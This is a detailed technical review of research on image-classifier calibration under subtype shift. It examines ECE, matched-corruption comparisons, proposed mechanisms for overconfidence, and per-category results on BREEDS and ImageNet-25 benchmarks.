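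The same holds for the other architectures. For each of the five, $r$ is lower on iNaturalist-25 (22% to 34%) than on ImageNet-25 (25% to 38%). These results show that confidence follows accuracy no better on wildlife, but the differences are modest and come from single training runs, so they don't show that it does worse.

The calibration gap also excludes the error a network already has on seen subtypes, so a small gap is no reason to trust its confidence on unseen ones. On iNaturalist-25, ResNet-50 has an ECE of 10.3 points on seen species and 19.3 on unseen species, so more than half of the error on unseen species is already present on seen ones. The ECE on unseen subtypes is nearly as high as the 21.7 on ImageNet-25, and a user would find the classifier's confidence about equally misleading in both cases.

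### How much do the checks add?

Su and colleagues report several checks on these results. They vary a good deal in what they can establish.

Critics of equal-width bins consider ECE unstable when many predictions fall into one bin. On ImageNet-25, the top bin, which holds confidences above about 93%, contains 80% of the predictions on seen subtypes and 50% of those on unseen ones. Su and colleagues therefore recomputed the calibration gap with bins that each hold about the same number of predictions, and no result changed by more than 0.7 points. A small change was almost guaranteed, because the ECE of these networks nearly equals mean confidence minus accuracy wherever the bin edges lie.

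Su and colleagues also computed the negative log-likelihood and the Brier score. Both rose from seen to unseen subtypes in all 22 combinations, and the combinations with the largest calibration gaps tended to have the largest rises (rank correlations of 0.96 and 0.95). They take this as evidence that the calibration gap is real and does not depend on the bins used to measure it, but a loss of accuracy raises both scores by itself.

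A made-up classifier shows how large that effect is. Give it ResNet-50's accuracies on ImageNet-25, and let it assign its top answer a probability of exactly 91.0% on every seen picture and exactly 60.7% on every unseen one. It spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other 24 supertypes, and when it is wrong, the right answer is equally likely to be any of them. This classifier is perfectly calibrated on both sets. With accuracy $a$, its expected Brier score is

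$$1 - a^2 - \frac{(1-a)^2}{24}$$

which comes to 0.172 on seen subtypes and 0.625 on unseen ones, a rise of about 0.45. The real ResNet-50's Brier score rose by 0.463. The negative log-likelihood of the made-up classifier rises by 1.33, compared with 1.46 for the real one. Rises of about the reported size can therefore occur with no miscalibration at all, and these two scores are weak support for the claim.

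The strongest evidence is that mean confidence and accuracy are far apart on unseen subtypes. Both are plain averages, so this difference doesn't depend on binning. Chance in the selection of test pictures cannot explain it either. Living-17 has the smallest test sets, with 1,700 pictures each, but its accuracy gap of 32.4 points still has a margin of error of only about 3 points, if the pictures are independent draws.

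The 1,700 unseen pictures in Living-17 are not quite independent, because they show only 34 kinds of animal, all from one split. Each number in Su and colleagues' main results comes from a single training run. They state that the calibration gaps kept their sign and were similar in size with a second random seed, but they give no figures. The 22 combinations are not 22 separate confirmations, because they share five splits and three of the five benchmarks draw their pictures from ImageNet. The work is a preprint, but its code and data are public, so other researchers could rerun it with new splits.

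### Average confidence as an estimate of accuracy

Some independent evidence comes from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022), which tests ways to estimate a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled pictures. The simplest method it tests uses the classifier's average confidence as the estimate, so an average of 82% predicts that 82% of the answers are correct. The method's error is the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so a test of the method is also a test of calibration.

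They applied it to all four BREEDS tasks, using DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 networks without pretraining, and averaged the results over four random seeds. The table shows the ResNet-50 results in percentage points, before any correction of the confidences. The threshold method in the last column is explained below.

| Task | Error of average confidence (seen / unseen) | Error of the threshold method (seen / unseen) |
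|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 27.8 / 39.0 | 9.4 / 17.1 |
| Entity-30 | 26.8 / 39.2 | 8.5 / 15.6 |
| Living-17 | 23.5 / 38.6 | 4.9 / 15.4 |
| Non-living-26 | 27.7 / 40.0 | 10.8 / 19.6 |

The gap between average confidence and accuracy was 11 to 15 points larger on unseen subtypes than on seen ones, and 13 to 17 points larger with DenseNet-121. Results varied little across seeds, with standard deviations of about 2 points or less, so a single unusual training run does not explain the difference. The results of Su and colleagues lack this repetition.

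Each figure is an average over 99 test sets, most of which contain pictures with synthetic damage such as blur or noise, so this is not a clean comparison of seen and unseen subtypes. The damage explains why the calibration errors are above 20 points even on seen subtypes, where Su and colleagues found an ECE of about 4 points for the same architecture on clean pictures. Both columns cover the same kinds of image change, so the difference between them roughly shows how much error unseen subtypes add. That difference is smaller than the 22 to 23 points that Su and colleagues found on Living-17 and Nonliving-26, perhaps because a network that already does badly on damaged pictures has less accuracy left to lose.

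The errors are also absolute values, so they don't directly show whether confidence was too high or too low. Overconfidence could easily produce an error as large as the one on Non-living-26, but underconfidence is an implausible explanation. Santurkar and colleagues' ResNet-50 was 41.8% accurate on clean pictures of the unseen subtypes in this task, and damage to the pictures would normally lower that. For a network with about this accuracy to be underconfident by 40 points, its mean confidence would have to be below 2%. But with 26 supertypes to choose from, its confidence in its top choice can't fall below 1/26, or 3.8%.

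Garg and colleagues tested another method, called difference of confidences, that comes even closer to the calibration gap. It takes the known accuracy on clean pictures of seen subtypes and subtracts however much confidence has fallen on the new pictures:

$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_{\text{new}} = \text{acc}_S - (\text{conf}_S - \text{conf}_{\text{new}})$$

This method assumes that accuracy falls by as much as confidence does, so its error is the absolute difference between the two falls. With ResNet-50, the error was 30 to 32 points on unseen subtypes, compared with 15 to 21 points on seen ones. Even when we know how overconfident a network was to begin with, the fall in its confidence is not a good guide to the fall in its accuracy.

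Despite both results, the confidences can still contain information about the loss of accuracy. Garg and colleagues propose a method that uses the same probabilities to set a threshold. It picks the confidence level at which the share of seen-subtype predictions above that level equals the accuracy on seen subtypes. If 90% of those predictions are right, for example, it picks the level that 90% of them exceed. It then estimates accuracy on new pictures as the share of their predictions above the same level. The last column of the table shows that its error on unseen subtypes was 15 to 20 points, at most about half the error of average confidence.

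The threshold method does better because it counts how many predictions fall below a high confidence level and ignores how far each one drops. The ImageNet-25 results of Su and colleagues fit this. The share of predictions with confidence above about 93% fell from 80% to 50%, while the accuracy of the five networks fell by 29 to 34 points. Mean confidence fell by only 9 to 11 points, because many of the predictions that dropped below that level still had fairly high confidence. So the networks do become less sure of many pictures of unseen subtypes, but not by enough to match the fall in accuracy. The threshold method's errors are still 7 to 11 points larger on unseen subtypes than on seen ones, and are too large for the method to replace labelled pictures.

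## Do unseen subtypes differ from damaged images that cost the same accuracy?

Any loss of accuracy might leave a classifier overconfident, whether the cause is unseen subtypes or damaged images. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) added 16 types of synthetic damage, at five intensities each, to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the damage increased. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had an ECE above 10.2 points on half of the 80 damaged test sets, and above 16.4 points on a quarter of them.

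Corruption therefore causes miscalibration too. Su and colleagues asked whether subtype shift causes more of it when both reduce accuracy by the same amount. Without that condition, the comparison means little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that light JPEG compression lowers a network's accuracy by 3 points and its confidence by 2, while new breeds lower them by 30 and 11. Confidence falls further on the new breeds, but so does accuracy. Comparing the confidence drop as a share of the accuracy drop (67% and 37%) is better but still unreliable, because the share may shrink as the damage grows, and heavy compression might also end up at 37%. If accuracy falls equally under both shifts and confidence falls one point less under one than under the other, the shift with the smaller confidence drop has added one more point of overconfidence.

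### Matching the damage to the subtype shift

Su and colleagues took their corruptions from ImageNet-C, the collection by Hendrycks and Dietterich. Its 15 types belong to four families:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Many of the types of damage imitate flaws in real photographs, such as Gaussian noise in low light and motion blur when the camera moves quickly.

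The five severity levels have no common scale. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so they divide each network's errors on a corruption by AlexNet's errors on the same corruption. That makes it easier to compare networks, but it doesn't show how much fog is equivalent to a set of new breeds. Su and colleagues worked this out separately for each corruption:

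1. They measured ResNet-50's accuracy and confidence on clean test pictures of seen subtypes.
2. They applied one corruption to the same pictures at each of the five severities, and recorded how much accuracy and confidence fell.
3. They found the point between two severities where the accuracy loss equalled the loss from subtype shift, and estimated the confidence loss at that point.
4. They repeated this for all 15 corruptions and averaged the results.

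Here is step 3 with invented numbers. Subtype shift costs 30 points of accuracy. Fog costs 22 points of accuracy and 13 of confidence at severity 2, and 34 and 22 at severity 3. The target of 30 is two thirds of the way from 22 to 34, so the estimated confidence loss is two thirds of the way from 13 to 22:

$$13 + \frac{30 - 22}{34 - 22} \times (22 - 13) = 19$$

The average includes a corruption only if its five severities produce accuracy losses both below and above the target. Fog, for example, would be left out if the mildest fog lowered accuracy by more than the 30-point target, or if the thickest lowered it by less.

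Su and colleagues corrupted their own test pictures instead of using the published ImageNet-C files, so the clean and corrupted pictures show the same animals and objects and differ only in image quality. They also decided against using the single corruption closest to the target, because a different spacing of the severity levels could change which corruption is closest.

### Confidence falls further under corruption

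The table gives the results for ResNet-50 in percentage points. The last two columns show the overconfidence that each shift adds, which is the accuracy loss minus the confidence loss. These values are approximate because they use accuracy losses from the main results, which differ slightly from those in the matched analysis. CIFAR-100 has no matched result.

| Benchmark | Corruptions averaged | Accuracy lost | Confidence lost: corruption | Confidence lost: subtype shift | Overconfidence added: corruption | Overconfidence added: subtype shift |
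|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 14 | 30.3 | 18.6 | 10.8 | 11.7 | 19.5 |
| Living-17 | 11 | 32.4 | 19.0 | 8.9 | 13.4 | 23.5 |
| Nonliving-26 | 11 | 38.6 | 23.1 | 16.2 | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| iNaturalist-25 | 3 | 12.6 | 8.3 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 8.8 |
| Average | | 28.5 | 17.3 | 9.9 | 11.2 | 18.6 |

On all four benchmarks, confidence fell further under corruption than on unseen subtypes, 1.4 times as far on Nonliving-26 and about 2.2 times as far on iNaturalist-25. Su and colleagues conclude that the overconfidence is not a general consequence of losing accuracy. Their averages contradict their further claim that the failure "does not appear" under matched corruption, because confidence there fell only about 60% to 65% as much as accuracy. The rest of the accuracy loss became overconfidence.

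On ImageNet-25, the network is overconfident on both corrupted images and unseen subtypes, but more so on unseen subtypes. It is right about 61% of the time in both cases, while its mean confidence is about 75% on corrupted images and 82% on unseen subtypes. Corruption added about 12 points of overconfidence and subtype shift added 19 to 20, so ordinary image damage would account for about three fifths of the overconfidence found on unseen subtypes.

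Another number in the preprint doesn't fit these results. Su and colleagues also compare the ResNet-50 trained from scratch on ImageNet-25 with a pretrained network, for which the difference between corruption and subtype shift nearly vanishes. There they report that the ResNet-50's confidence loss under corruption was 0.76 of its accuracy loss, but losses of 18.6 points in confidence and about 30 in accuracy give a ratio of only 0.61 or 0.62. With a ratio of 0.76, confidence would have fallen by about 23 points, and corruption would have added only 7 points of overconfidence. They don't explain the mismatch. The higher ratio may include severities that lower accuracy by more or less than subtype shift does. Both ratios are well above the 0.37 for subtype shift, so subtype shift still causes more overconfidence for the same accuracy loss, but the size of the difference on ImageNet-25 is less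 certain than it appears from the table.

### Could something else explain the difference?

The 10-point difference is unlikely to come from chance in the selection of test pictures. Living-17's accuracy loss has a margin of error of about 3 points, and confidence fell by roughly 0.6 points for each point of accuracy lost to corruption, so that error would move the corruption figure by only about 2 points. Both figures also come from the same trained network, so if this training run happened to produce unusually high confidence everywhere, much of that would cancel out.

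Differences between corruptions are a more serious concern. The average of 18.6 points could mean that all 14 corruptions lowered confidence by 16 to 21 points, or that a few lowered it no more than subtype shift did. In the second case, unseen subtypes would fall within the ordinary range of image changes. Ovadia and colleagues' results suggest that the range may be wide, since their ResNet-50 had an ECE below 5.7 points on a quarter of the damaged test sets and above 16.4 on another quarter. However, those test sets include both mild and severe damage, so the spread is weak evidence of how much corruptions differ when they reduce accuracy equally.

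Ranking subtype shift among the individual corruptions by how much each lowers confidence would help show whether it differs from them. If it behaved like one more corruption from the same pool, it would have a 1 in 15 chance of lowering confidence the least on ImageNet-25, which has 14 corruptions. On iNaturalist-25, which has three, the chance would be 1 in 4, so even that result would be weak evidence of a difference. The real chances are probably higher, because some corruptions, such as the three kinds of noise, resemble each other and are not independent comparisons.

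Only three corruptions qualify on iNaturalist-25 because most others lower accuracy by more than 12.6 points even at the lowest severity. Those three are presumably among the mildest for wildlife photographs. Su and colleagues could have included more by treating the clean pictures as severity zero, where both losses are zero, and interpolating from there. Each benchmark's average therefore covers a different selection of corruptions, so the similar shares of 60% to 65% may be partly a coincidence.

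The two shifts also use different pictures, since corruption changes only the image quality, while unseen subtypes come with new photographs and new labels. Wrong labels would make the accuracy loss look larger than it is. Matching that loss would then take more severe corruption, which lowers confidence further and exaggerates the difference between the two shifts. On ImageNet-25, wrong labels could explain the whole difference only if the true accuracy loss were about 18 points instead of 30, assuming that confidence still fell by 0.61 points for each point of accuracy. About one in eight of the unseen test pictures would need to have the wrong supertype label while the network gave the right one. That is a lot of wrong labels, and the difference is largest on Living-17, which does not use the extra ImageNet-22K classes.

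Errors can also be distributed differently even when the average accuracy is the same. Fog affects every picture to some extent, whereas a network may classify almost all images of one unseen subtype correctly and almost all images of another incorrectly. This unevenness may partly explain why confidence stays high.

Su and colleagues ran the corruption test only on ResNet-50. On unseen subtypes in ImageNet-25, the vision transformer's confidence fell only a quarter as much as its accuracy. Its confidence may also fall unusually little under corruption, in which case the difference between the two shifts could be smaller for that network than for ResNet-50.

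### Natural changes without new subtypes

Tests on other kinds of image change can show whether corruption is an unusually easy case for confidence. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) compared synthetic and natural changes for about a dozen networks trained on ImageNet. The synthetic changes were the ImageNet-C corruptions and a few extra ones, divided into two groups. The natural changes included newly collected photographs, video frames, sketches, and renditions such as artworks, all showing classes the networks had seen in training.

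Guillory and colleagues introduced the difference-of-confidences method that Garg and colleagues later tested on BREEDS. In its simplest form, it assumes that accuracy falls by as much as confidence does. The two groups of corruptions lowered accuracy by about 32 and 33 points on average, and the assumption was off by 5.8 and 4.3 points. The natural changes lowered accuracy by only 23 points, but the assumption was off by 7.2 points, so a larger loss of accuracy doesn't explain the larger error.

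These figures also set a minimum for how much confidence fell. The errors are averages of absolute values, so the average drop in confidence can't be smaller than the average drop in accuracy by more than the error. Under corruption, confidence must have fallen by at least 82% as much as accuracy in one group and 87% in the other. The minimum for natural changes is 69%, and the true share is probably close to that, because Guillory and colleagues found that the estimates were too optimistic in nearly every natural case. They also tested undamaged photographs from ImageNet-A. Accuracy fell by 87 points and the assumption was off by 47, so confidence may have fallen by less than half as much as accuracy. That is closer to the result for unseen subtypes, but these photographs were chosen to make ImageNet classifiers fail, and the accuracy loss is far larger.

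These results match Su and colleagues' finding that corruption is a comparatively mild test of confidence, but the two sets of results differ on how mild, with shares of at least 82% in one case and about 60% in the other. Either the task or the training could explain the difference. Guillory and colleagues' networks chose among 1,000 classes, while Su and colleagues' ResNet-50 chose among 17 to 26 supertypes. Garg and colleagues' BREEDS results are closer to those of Su and colleagues, since the same method made much larger errors on BREEDS even for seen subtypes, where most of the test pictures were damaged.

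Two findings from Guillory and colleagues bear on the doubts about the matched comparison. For defocus blur and Gaussian blur, a line they had fitted to other corruptions predicted accuracy less well than unadjusted average confidence did, so the relation between confidence and accuracy varies by corruption. An average over corruptions can hide this. They also found that average confidence was within 5 points of accuracy on the video frames and on one set of newly collected photographs, while the largest errors came from sketches and renditions. New photographs of familiar classes don't seem to cause much overconfidence by themselves, although these two sets were also fairly easy.

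Later research gives more reasons not to use corruption as a substitute for other changes, but it does not repeat the matched comparison. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) tested whether networks that keep their accuracy under a given synthetic change also keep it under natural ones, and found no synthetic change that correlated strongly with all the natural changes. This result concerns accuracy, not confidence. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues note that most recent studies of calibration under shift used only synthetic corruptions. They trained 420 models on eight tasks with more realistic changes, including the unseen subtypes of Living-17 and Entity-30. None of the eight tasks uses synthetic corruption, so the study cannot show how unseen subtypes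 and corrupted images compare at equal accuracy loss.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that corrections to a network's confidence became less effective as synthetic image corruption grew more severe, and could even make calibration worse. The same happened on ImageNet-V2, a set of newly collected photographs. Natural and synthetic changes can therefore cause the same kind of failure, even if they add different amounts of overconfidence.

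### What a fall in confidence means without labels

The difference matters to anyone who monitors a classifier by its average confidence. On ImageNet-25, confidence fell 10.8 points on unseen subtypes while accuracy fell 30 points. If confidence falls by about 0.61 points for each point of accuracy lost under corruption, the same fall in confidence would mean an accuracy loss of only about 18 points. A developer who used corrupted images to decide when to raise an alarm would underestimate the accuracy lost on unseen subtypes.

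Garg and colleagues prove that no method of estimating accuracy from unlabelled data can work for every kind of change. In their example, the inputs from two classes form overlapping bell curves, and after deployment more inputs come from the region around the first curve. The first class may have become more common, or the mix of inputs may have changed while the chance that each input belongs to the first class stayed the same. The unlabelled inputs look identical in both cases, but the classifier's error rate differs.

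## Why does confidence stay high, and which categories are hit hardest?

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a network stays confident on unfamiliar pictures. Most of the evidence comes from wholly new categories or damaged images, so applying these explanations to unseen subtypes involves some guesswork. The evidence on which supertypes are most affected is more direct, because Su and colleagues report results for all 25 supertypes in ImageNet-25 and ran an experiment on one possible cause.

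### Training does not correct what it never meets

Li and Hoiem attribute this overconfidence to training, which lowers the network's average error only on the training pictures. If those pictures include no Dalmatians, mistakes on Dalmatians don't count toward the average, so training never corrects an overconfident answer about one. The output for a Dalmatian is a by-product of what the network learned from other animals, and Li and Hoiem call this output "unregulated and unstable".

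Li and Hoiem support this conjecture with work by Novak and colleagues, who found that networks are less sensitive to small changes in a picture when the picture is close to the training data. But an unstable output could be too cautious just as easily as too confident. Synthetic fog and noise are normally absent from training too, so the conjecture doesn't explain why confidence should stay higher on unseen subtypes than on corrupted images that reduce accuracy by the same amount.

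If training doesn't determine a network's output for unfamiliar pictures, networks that start from different random weights should disagree about them, and averaging their answers should lower the confidence. This fits Li and Hoiem's finding that an average of ten recalibrated networks did best overall among the methods they compared.

### Familiar features that point the wrong way

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, look at how confidence arises inside the network. The layers before the last one act as feature detectors. Each detector $i$ produces a number $h_i$, its activation, which is typically large when some pattern such as fur is in the picture. The last layer adds up the activations, with a separate set of weights for each label, to get the logits:

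$$z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\, h_i$$

They hypothesize that a new kind of object lowers the top logit mainly because familiar features are missing, and that the network has few features that respond to novelty itself.

To test this, they trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Pictures from those six classes strongly activated about ten features on average, while pictures from the other four activated about six. They then trained another network on eight kinds of object, including dogs and trains, and tested it on seven new kinds, including cats and buses. They blurred only the object in each picture to identify the features that depend on the object rather than the background. Weaker activation of the features that normally support a label explained nearly all the variation in how far the top logit fell on new objects.

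Blurring a familiar object had much the same effect on the top logit as replacing it with a new one. Dietterich and Guyer measured how well the top logit separates familiar objects from new ones using the AUROC, the probability that a random familiar picture scores higher than a random new one (0.5 is chance). The AUROC was 0.67 when all the pictures were sharp and 0.54 when the familiar objects were blurred.

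The classifiers had no correct label for any of these new objects, so extending the result to unseen subtypes is an inference, though a natural one. A sharp photo of a Dalmatian shows a dog's ears, snout and legs, so it should activate many of the same features as a photo of a poodle. Heavy blur weakens those features even in a photo of a poodle, which would explain why corruption lowers confidence more than subtype shift does.

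For accuracy to fall while confidence stays high, however, the familiar features have to point to the wrong supertype. If a Dalmatian activated all the right dog features, the network would label it correctly. Take the earlier logits of 4, 2 and 1 for dog, cat and bear, which gave "dog" a confidence of 84%. If damage to the picture weakens the evidence and halves all three logits, the answer is still "dog", but its confidence drops to 63%. Suppose instead that an unseen breed has a bear's build and coat, which give the network strong evidence for the wrong answer. If its logits are 1, 2 and 4, the network answers "bear" with 84% confidence.

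Some of the new objects in Dietterich and Guyer's test strongly activated familiar features. In the pictures of new objects with the highest top logits, these features contributed more to the logit than they did for an average familiar object.

A network can confidently mistake new categories for similar-looking familiar ones, which Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) call the "familiarity trap" in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*. They trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on 745 bird species from iNat2021 and used the top logit to detect species the networks had not seen. The AUROC was only 0.68 for new species with a close relative in training, and detection generally improved for more distant relatives. But plants and fungi were harder to detect than some organisms more closely related to birds. Lang and colleagues suggest that plants look familiar because they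 often appear in the background of the training photos.

Their networks had to name the species, so every confident answer to a new species was wrong. If a network only has to name the order, and a new owl looks like a familiar owl, it will probably answer "owl", and high confidence is justified. Resemblance causes confident errors about supertypes only when an unseen subtype looks more like something from another supertype.

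*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) describes a similar difficulty in anomaly detection. Anomalies that keep many familiar features are hard to detect with methods that rely on the absence of such features, so the paper adds a separate score for novelty.

### Drift towards the average label

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, come closest to testing a mechanism on unseen subtypes. They found that as pictures become less like the training data, a classifier's probabilities tend to move towards the label frequencies in the training set, which are the best prediction it could make without using the picture. On Living-17, that would be about 6% for each of the 17 supertypes, since they have about the same number of training pictures.

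Their explanation depends on a constant that the last layer adds to the weighted sum above to get each label's logit. If the features shrink towards zero, only these constants are left, and the picture no longer affects the answer. Kang and colleagues checked this on rotated digits, noisy CIFAR-10 pictures, and sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. In each case, the signal in the later layers weakened as the pictures differed more from the training data. On the digits and CIFAR-10, the constants alone also gave predictions close to the label frequencies.

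They also proved that, in a simplified type of deep network, training pushes the weights of each layer towards a single direction, and features that don't line up with it fade in the next layer. A new picture therefore produces a strong output only if its features lie along directions that the training pictures use. A picture of an unseen dog breed could easily meet that condition.

Kang and colleagues included Living-17 and Non-living-26 among their datasets, using ResNet-18 networks and five training runs for each. The predicted probabilities moved towards the label frequencies on unseen subtypes there too, which matches Su and colleagues' finding that confidence always falls somewhat. Kang and colleagues did not measure whether the features weakened on these two datasets, so the proposed cause of the drift has not been tested on unseen subtypes.

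Across the datasets, the probabilities moved further when a simple classifier could more easily tell the test pictures from the training pictures. If this also holds for unseen subtypes, those that look much like the training data will lower confidence only a little, even if the classifier makes many mistakes on them. Kang and colleagues did not test this directly by comparing shifts that reduce accuracy by the same amount.

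The exceptions that Kang and colleagues found fit the idea that familiar features can mislead a network. When photos contained impulse noise, which scatters stray pixels over the picture, a network that estimated people's ages from their faces produced stronger features and predicted higher ages instead of drifting towards the average. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Digits with pixel changes designed to cause mistakes also produced stronger features than ordinary digits.

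### Rare groups, unusual pictures and broad labels

Su and colleagues suggest another mechanism, based on a 2025 theory by Lyu, Zhou and Zhong. As they summarise it, training inflates the logits of groups with few examples, so the network becomes overconfident on them without losing accuracy. They call unseen subtypes the extreme case, but the theory doesn't easily apply to them. A breed with no training pictures has no training logits to inflate, and accuracy on unseen subtypes does fall, usually by a lot. The theory may apply better to whole supertypes with little training data. "Fungus", which has one seen subtype, has the highest ECE on *seen* pictures of all 25 supertypes, at 17.2 points. "Beverage" also has one seen subtype, but its ECE on seen pictures is only 4.8 points. Su and colleagues did not measure training logits, so this mechanism is a conjecture too.

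Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) report that classifiers are more overconfident on atypical inputs. This finding describes the same pattern for individual pictures but doesn't explain it. It is also unclear whether unseen subtypes count as atypical for the networks of Su and colleagues, since a distance measure on the networks' features ranked unseen subtypes as slightly less unusual than seen ones.

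Training on broad labels is not the main cause of overconfidence on unseen subtypes. It might contribute, because a network trained only to output "dog" does not need to distinguish breeds. Su and colleagues tested this by training networks to name the seen subtypes, then freezing them and fitting a new last layer for the supertypes. On CIFAR-100 and the two BREEDS tasks, the calibration gap changed by less than 6 points, and sometimes grew.

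### Dogs do well and big cats do badly

ImageNet-25 can show which supertypes are hit hardest because the number of seen subtypes varies widely across them. The table shows results for some of the 25 supertypes, using the ResNet-50 trained from scratch.

| Supertype | Seen subtypes | Accuracy on seen subtypes | Accuracy on unseen subtypes | ECE on unseen subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 117 | 98.7% | 96.0% | 2.2 |
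| Bird | 34 | 97.7% | 91.3% | 3.5 |
| Fruit | 13 | 92.7% | 71.7% | 11.4 |
| Amphibian | 8 | 92.3% | 82.0% | 9.8 |
| Cat | 5 | 89.7% | 67.0% | 20.2 |
| Utensil | 5 | 80.7% | 34.7% | 39.2 |
| Big cat | 3 | 96.0% | 5.3% | 80.6 |
| Bear | 2 | 88.3% | 19.3% | 60.0 |
| Beverage | 1 | 92.0% | 32.7% | 33.2 |
| Fungus | 1 | 70.9% | 17.3% | 56.3 |

The network is almost as accurate on new dog breeds as on familiar ones, and its confidence nearly matches its accuracy. On new big cats it is almost always wrong, yet its mean confidence is about 86%. Across all 25 supertypes, Su and colleagues found that those with more seen subtypes tended to have less overconfidence on unseen ones (rank correlation −0.82, where −1 would mean the pattern held without exception).

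A few supertypes account for much of the calibration error on unseen subtypes. The five with three or fewer seen subtypes (the last four in the table and aquatic mammals) have an average ECE of 53 points on unseen subtypes, compared with 15 for the other 20.

Su and colleagues checked whether the correlation merely reflects how hard each supertype is. They fitted a regression that predicts overconfidence from $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of seen subtypes, and from accuracy on seen subtypes. The $1/\sqrt{n}$ term had a clear effect, at 4.2 times its standard error, but accuracy had no clear effect. However, accuracy on seen subtypes is a poor measure of how hard the unseen ones are. For example, the network correctly classifies 96% of big cats from seen subtypes but almost none from unseen subtypes.

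Categories with more subtypes also have more training pictures. ImageNet-25 averages about 1,300 training pictures per seen subtype, so "dog" has roughly 150,000 and "fungus" perhaps 1,300. We therefore can't tell from the correlation how much of the benefit comes from more subtypes and how much from more pictures.

Unequal numbers of pictures can also distort the comparison, because Su and colleagues group the test pictures by their true supertype. Suppose 90 of 100 ambiguous pictures show dogs and 10 show bears, and a network answers "dog" with 90% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated on the whole set. But it looks underconfident by 10 points on the dogs, where its accuracy is 100%, and overconfident by 90 points on the bears, where its accuracy is zero. A network that favours common supertypes on ambiguous pictures will therefore look most overconfident on the rare ones. This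 bias can't be very strong on familiar pictures, since the network gets 88% of seen bears right, but it could matter more when the features are ambiguous. Grouping the results by the network's *answer* would avoid this distortion and be more useful in practice, because users see the answer without knowing the true supertype.

The number of seen subtypes is also at best a rough guide. "Utensil" and "cat" both have five, but the ECE on unseen utensils is almost twice as high as on unseen cats. Su and colleagues found that keeping only the half of the supertypes with the most seen subtypes lowers average overconfidence from 21.6 points to 10.2, but they acknowledge that the count does not show which individual supertype will fail. Two other possible warning signs, the spread of a supertype's features and the margin of confidence, had no predictive value.

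### What went wrong with big cats?

The network classified only about 16 of roughly 300 test pictures correctly (5.3%). Random guessing among 25 supertypes would get about 12 right. But the network's mean confidence was 86%, so it was not guessing. Something in the pictures led it to choose other supertypes with high confidence.

The most likely wrong answer for the new big cats is "cat", which is a separate supertype in this benchmark. If the network gave that answer for most of them, the errors would be due more to where the benchmark draws its boundaries than to a failure to recognise the animals, much like the split between streetcars and buses in CIFAR-100. The mistake would still matter to anyone who needs to tell a leopard from a domestic cat. Su and colleagues do not report which wrong answers the network gave. A table of true supertypes against predicted ones would settle the question.

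Label overlap is a less likely explanation, because it would make accuracy look too high. Wrong labels could explain the low accuracy only if nearly all the pictures showed something other than a big cat.

The choice of training animals may matter more. ImageNet-1K has six big cats: the leopard, snow leopard, jaguar, lion, tiger and cheetah. As with bears and insects, Su and colleagues count fewer seen subtypes (three) and do not name them. If all three were spotted, the network would have learned "big cat" from training images with no lions or tigers.

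Leaving out big cats lowers the average ECE on unseen subtypes only from 22.5 to 20.1 points, so they don't account for the overall result. The correlation of −0.82 is calculated from ranks, so their extreme score gets no extra weight.

### Adding subtypes without adding pictures

Su and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet-25 with one, two, three or four seen subtypes per supertype. They kept the number of training pictures per supertype fixed to separate the effect of more subtypes from the effect of more pictures, so a network with more subtypes had fewer pictures of each. The table shows their results, along with the accuracy gap and the last column, which are calculated from them.

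| Seen subtypes per supertype | Accuracy (seen → unseen) | Accuracy gap | ECE (seen → unseen) | Calibration gap | Calibration gap as a share of accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.8 → 26.1 | 53.7 | 1.9 → 32.5 | 30.6 | 57% |
| 2 | 85.2 → 35.9 | 49.3 | 3.3 → 32.2 | 28.9 | 59% |
| 3 | 85.6 → 44.4 | 41.2 | 4.0 → 27.8 | 23.8 | 58% |
| 4 | 85.8 → 45.8 | 40.0 | 3.2 → 25.8 | 22.6 | 57% |

The calibration gap fell by 8 points when the number of training subtypes rose from one to four. Su and colleagues conclude that training on more subtypes *causes* less overconfidence on unseen ones. This is true of the total amount of overconfidence, and the experiment is much better evidence than the correlation because the number of pictures was fixed.

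But the accuracy gap shrank in the same proportion. In all four networks, the calibration gap was 57% to 59% of the accuracy gap, so confidence followed accuracy no more closely with four subtypes than with one. The extra subtypes helped the network classify more of the new pictures correctly, so its confidence exceeded its accuracy by less. Anything else that reduced the loss of accuracy might have narrowed the calibration gap just as much.

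More variety in training raised the network's mean confidence on unseen subtypes from about 59% with one seen subtype to 72% with four, estimated by adding ECE to accuracy. Overconfidence fell only because accuracy rose faster, by 20 points compared with 13 for confidence.

The individual steps are less convincing than the overall trend. From one subtype to two, the calibration gap narrowed by 1.7 points, mostly because calibration on seen subtypes got worse, while the ECE on unseen subtypes hardly changed. From three subtypes to four, the gap narrowed by only 1.2 points. Each row appears to be a single training run, and in Garg and colleagues' BREEDS tests, results varied between runs by up to about 2 points.

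The experiment is also least informative about the supertypes with the fewest seen subtypes, which include the most overconfident ones. Big cats, bears, aquatic mammals, beverages and fungi all have fewer than four seen subtypes, so the experiment could not include them in every step. Su and colleagues say that they capped the number of subtypes but do not explain how they handled these five supertypes.

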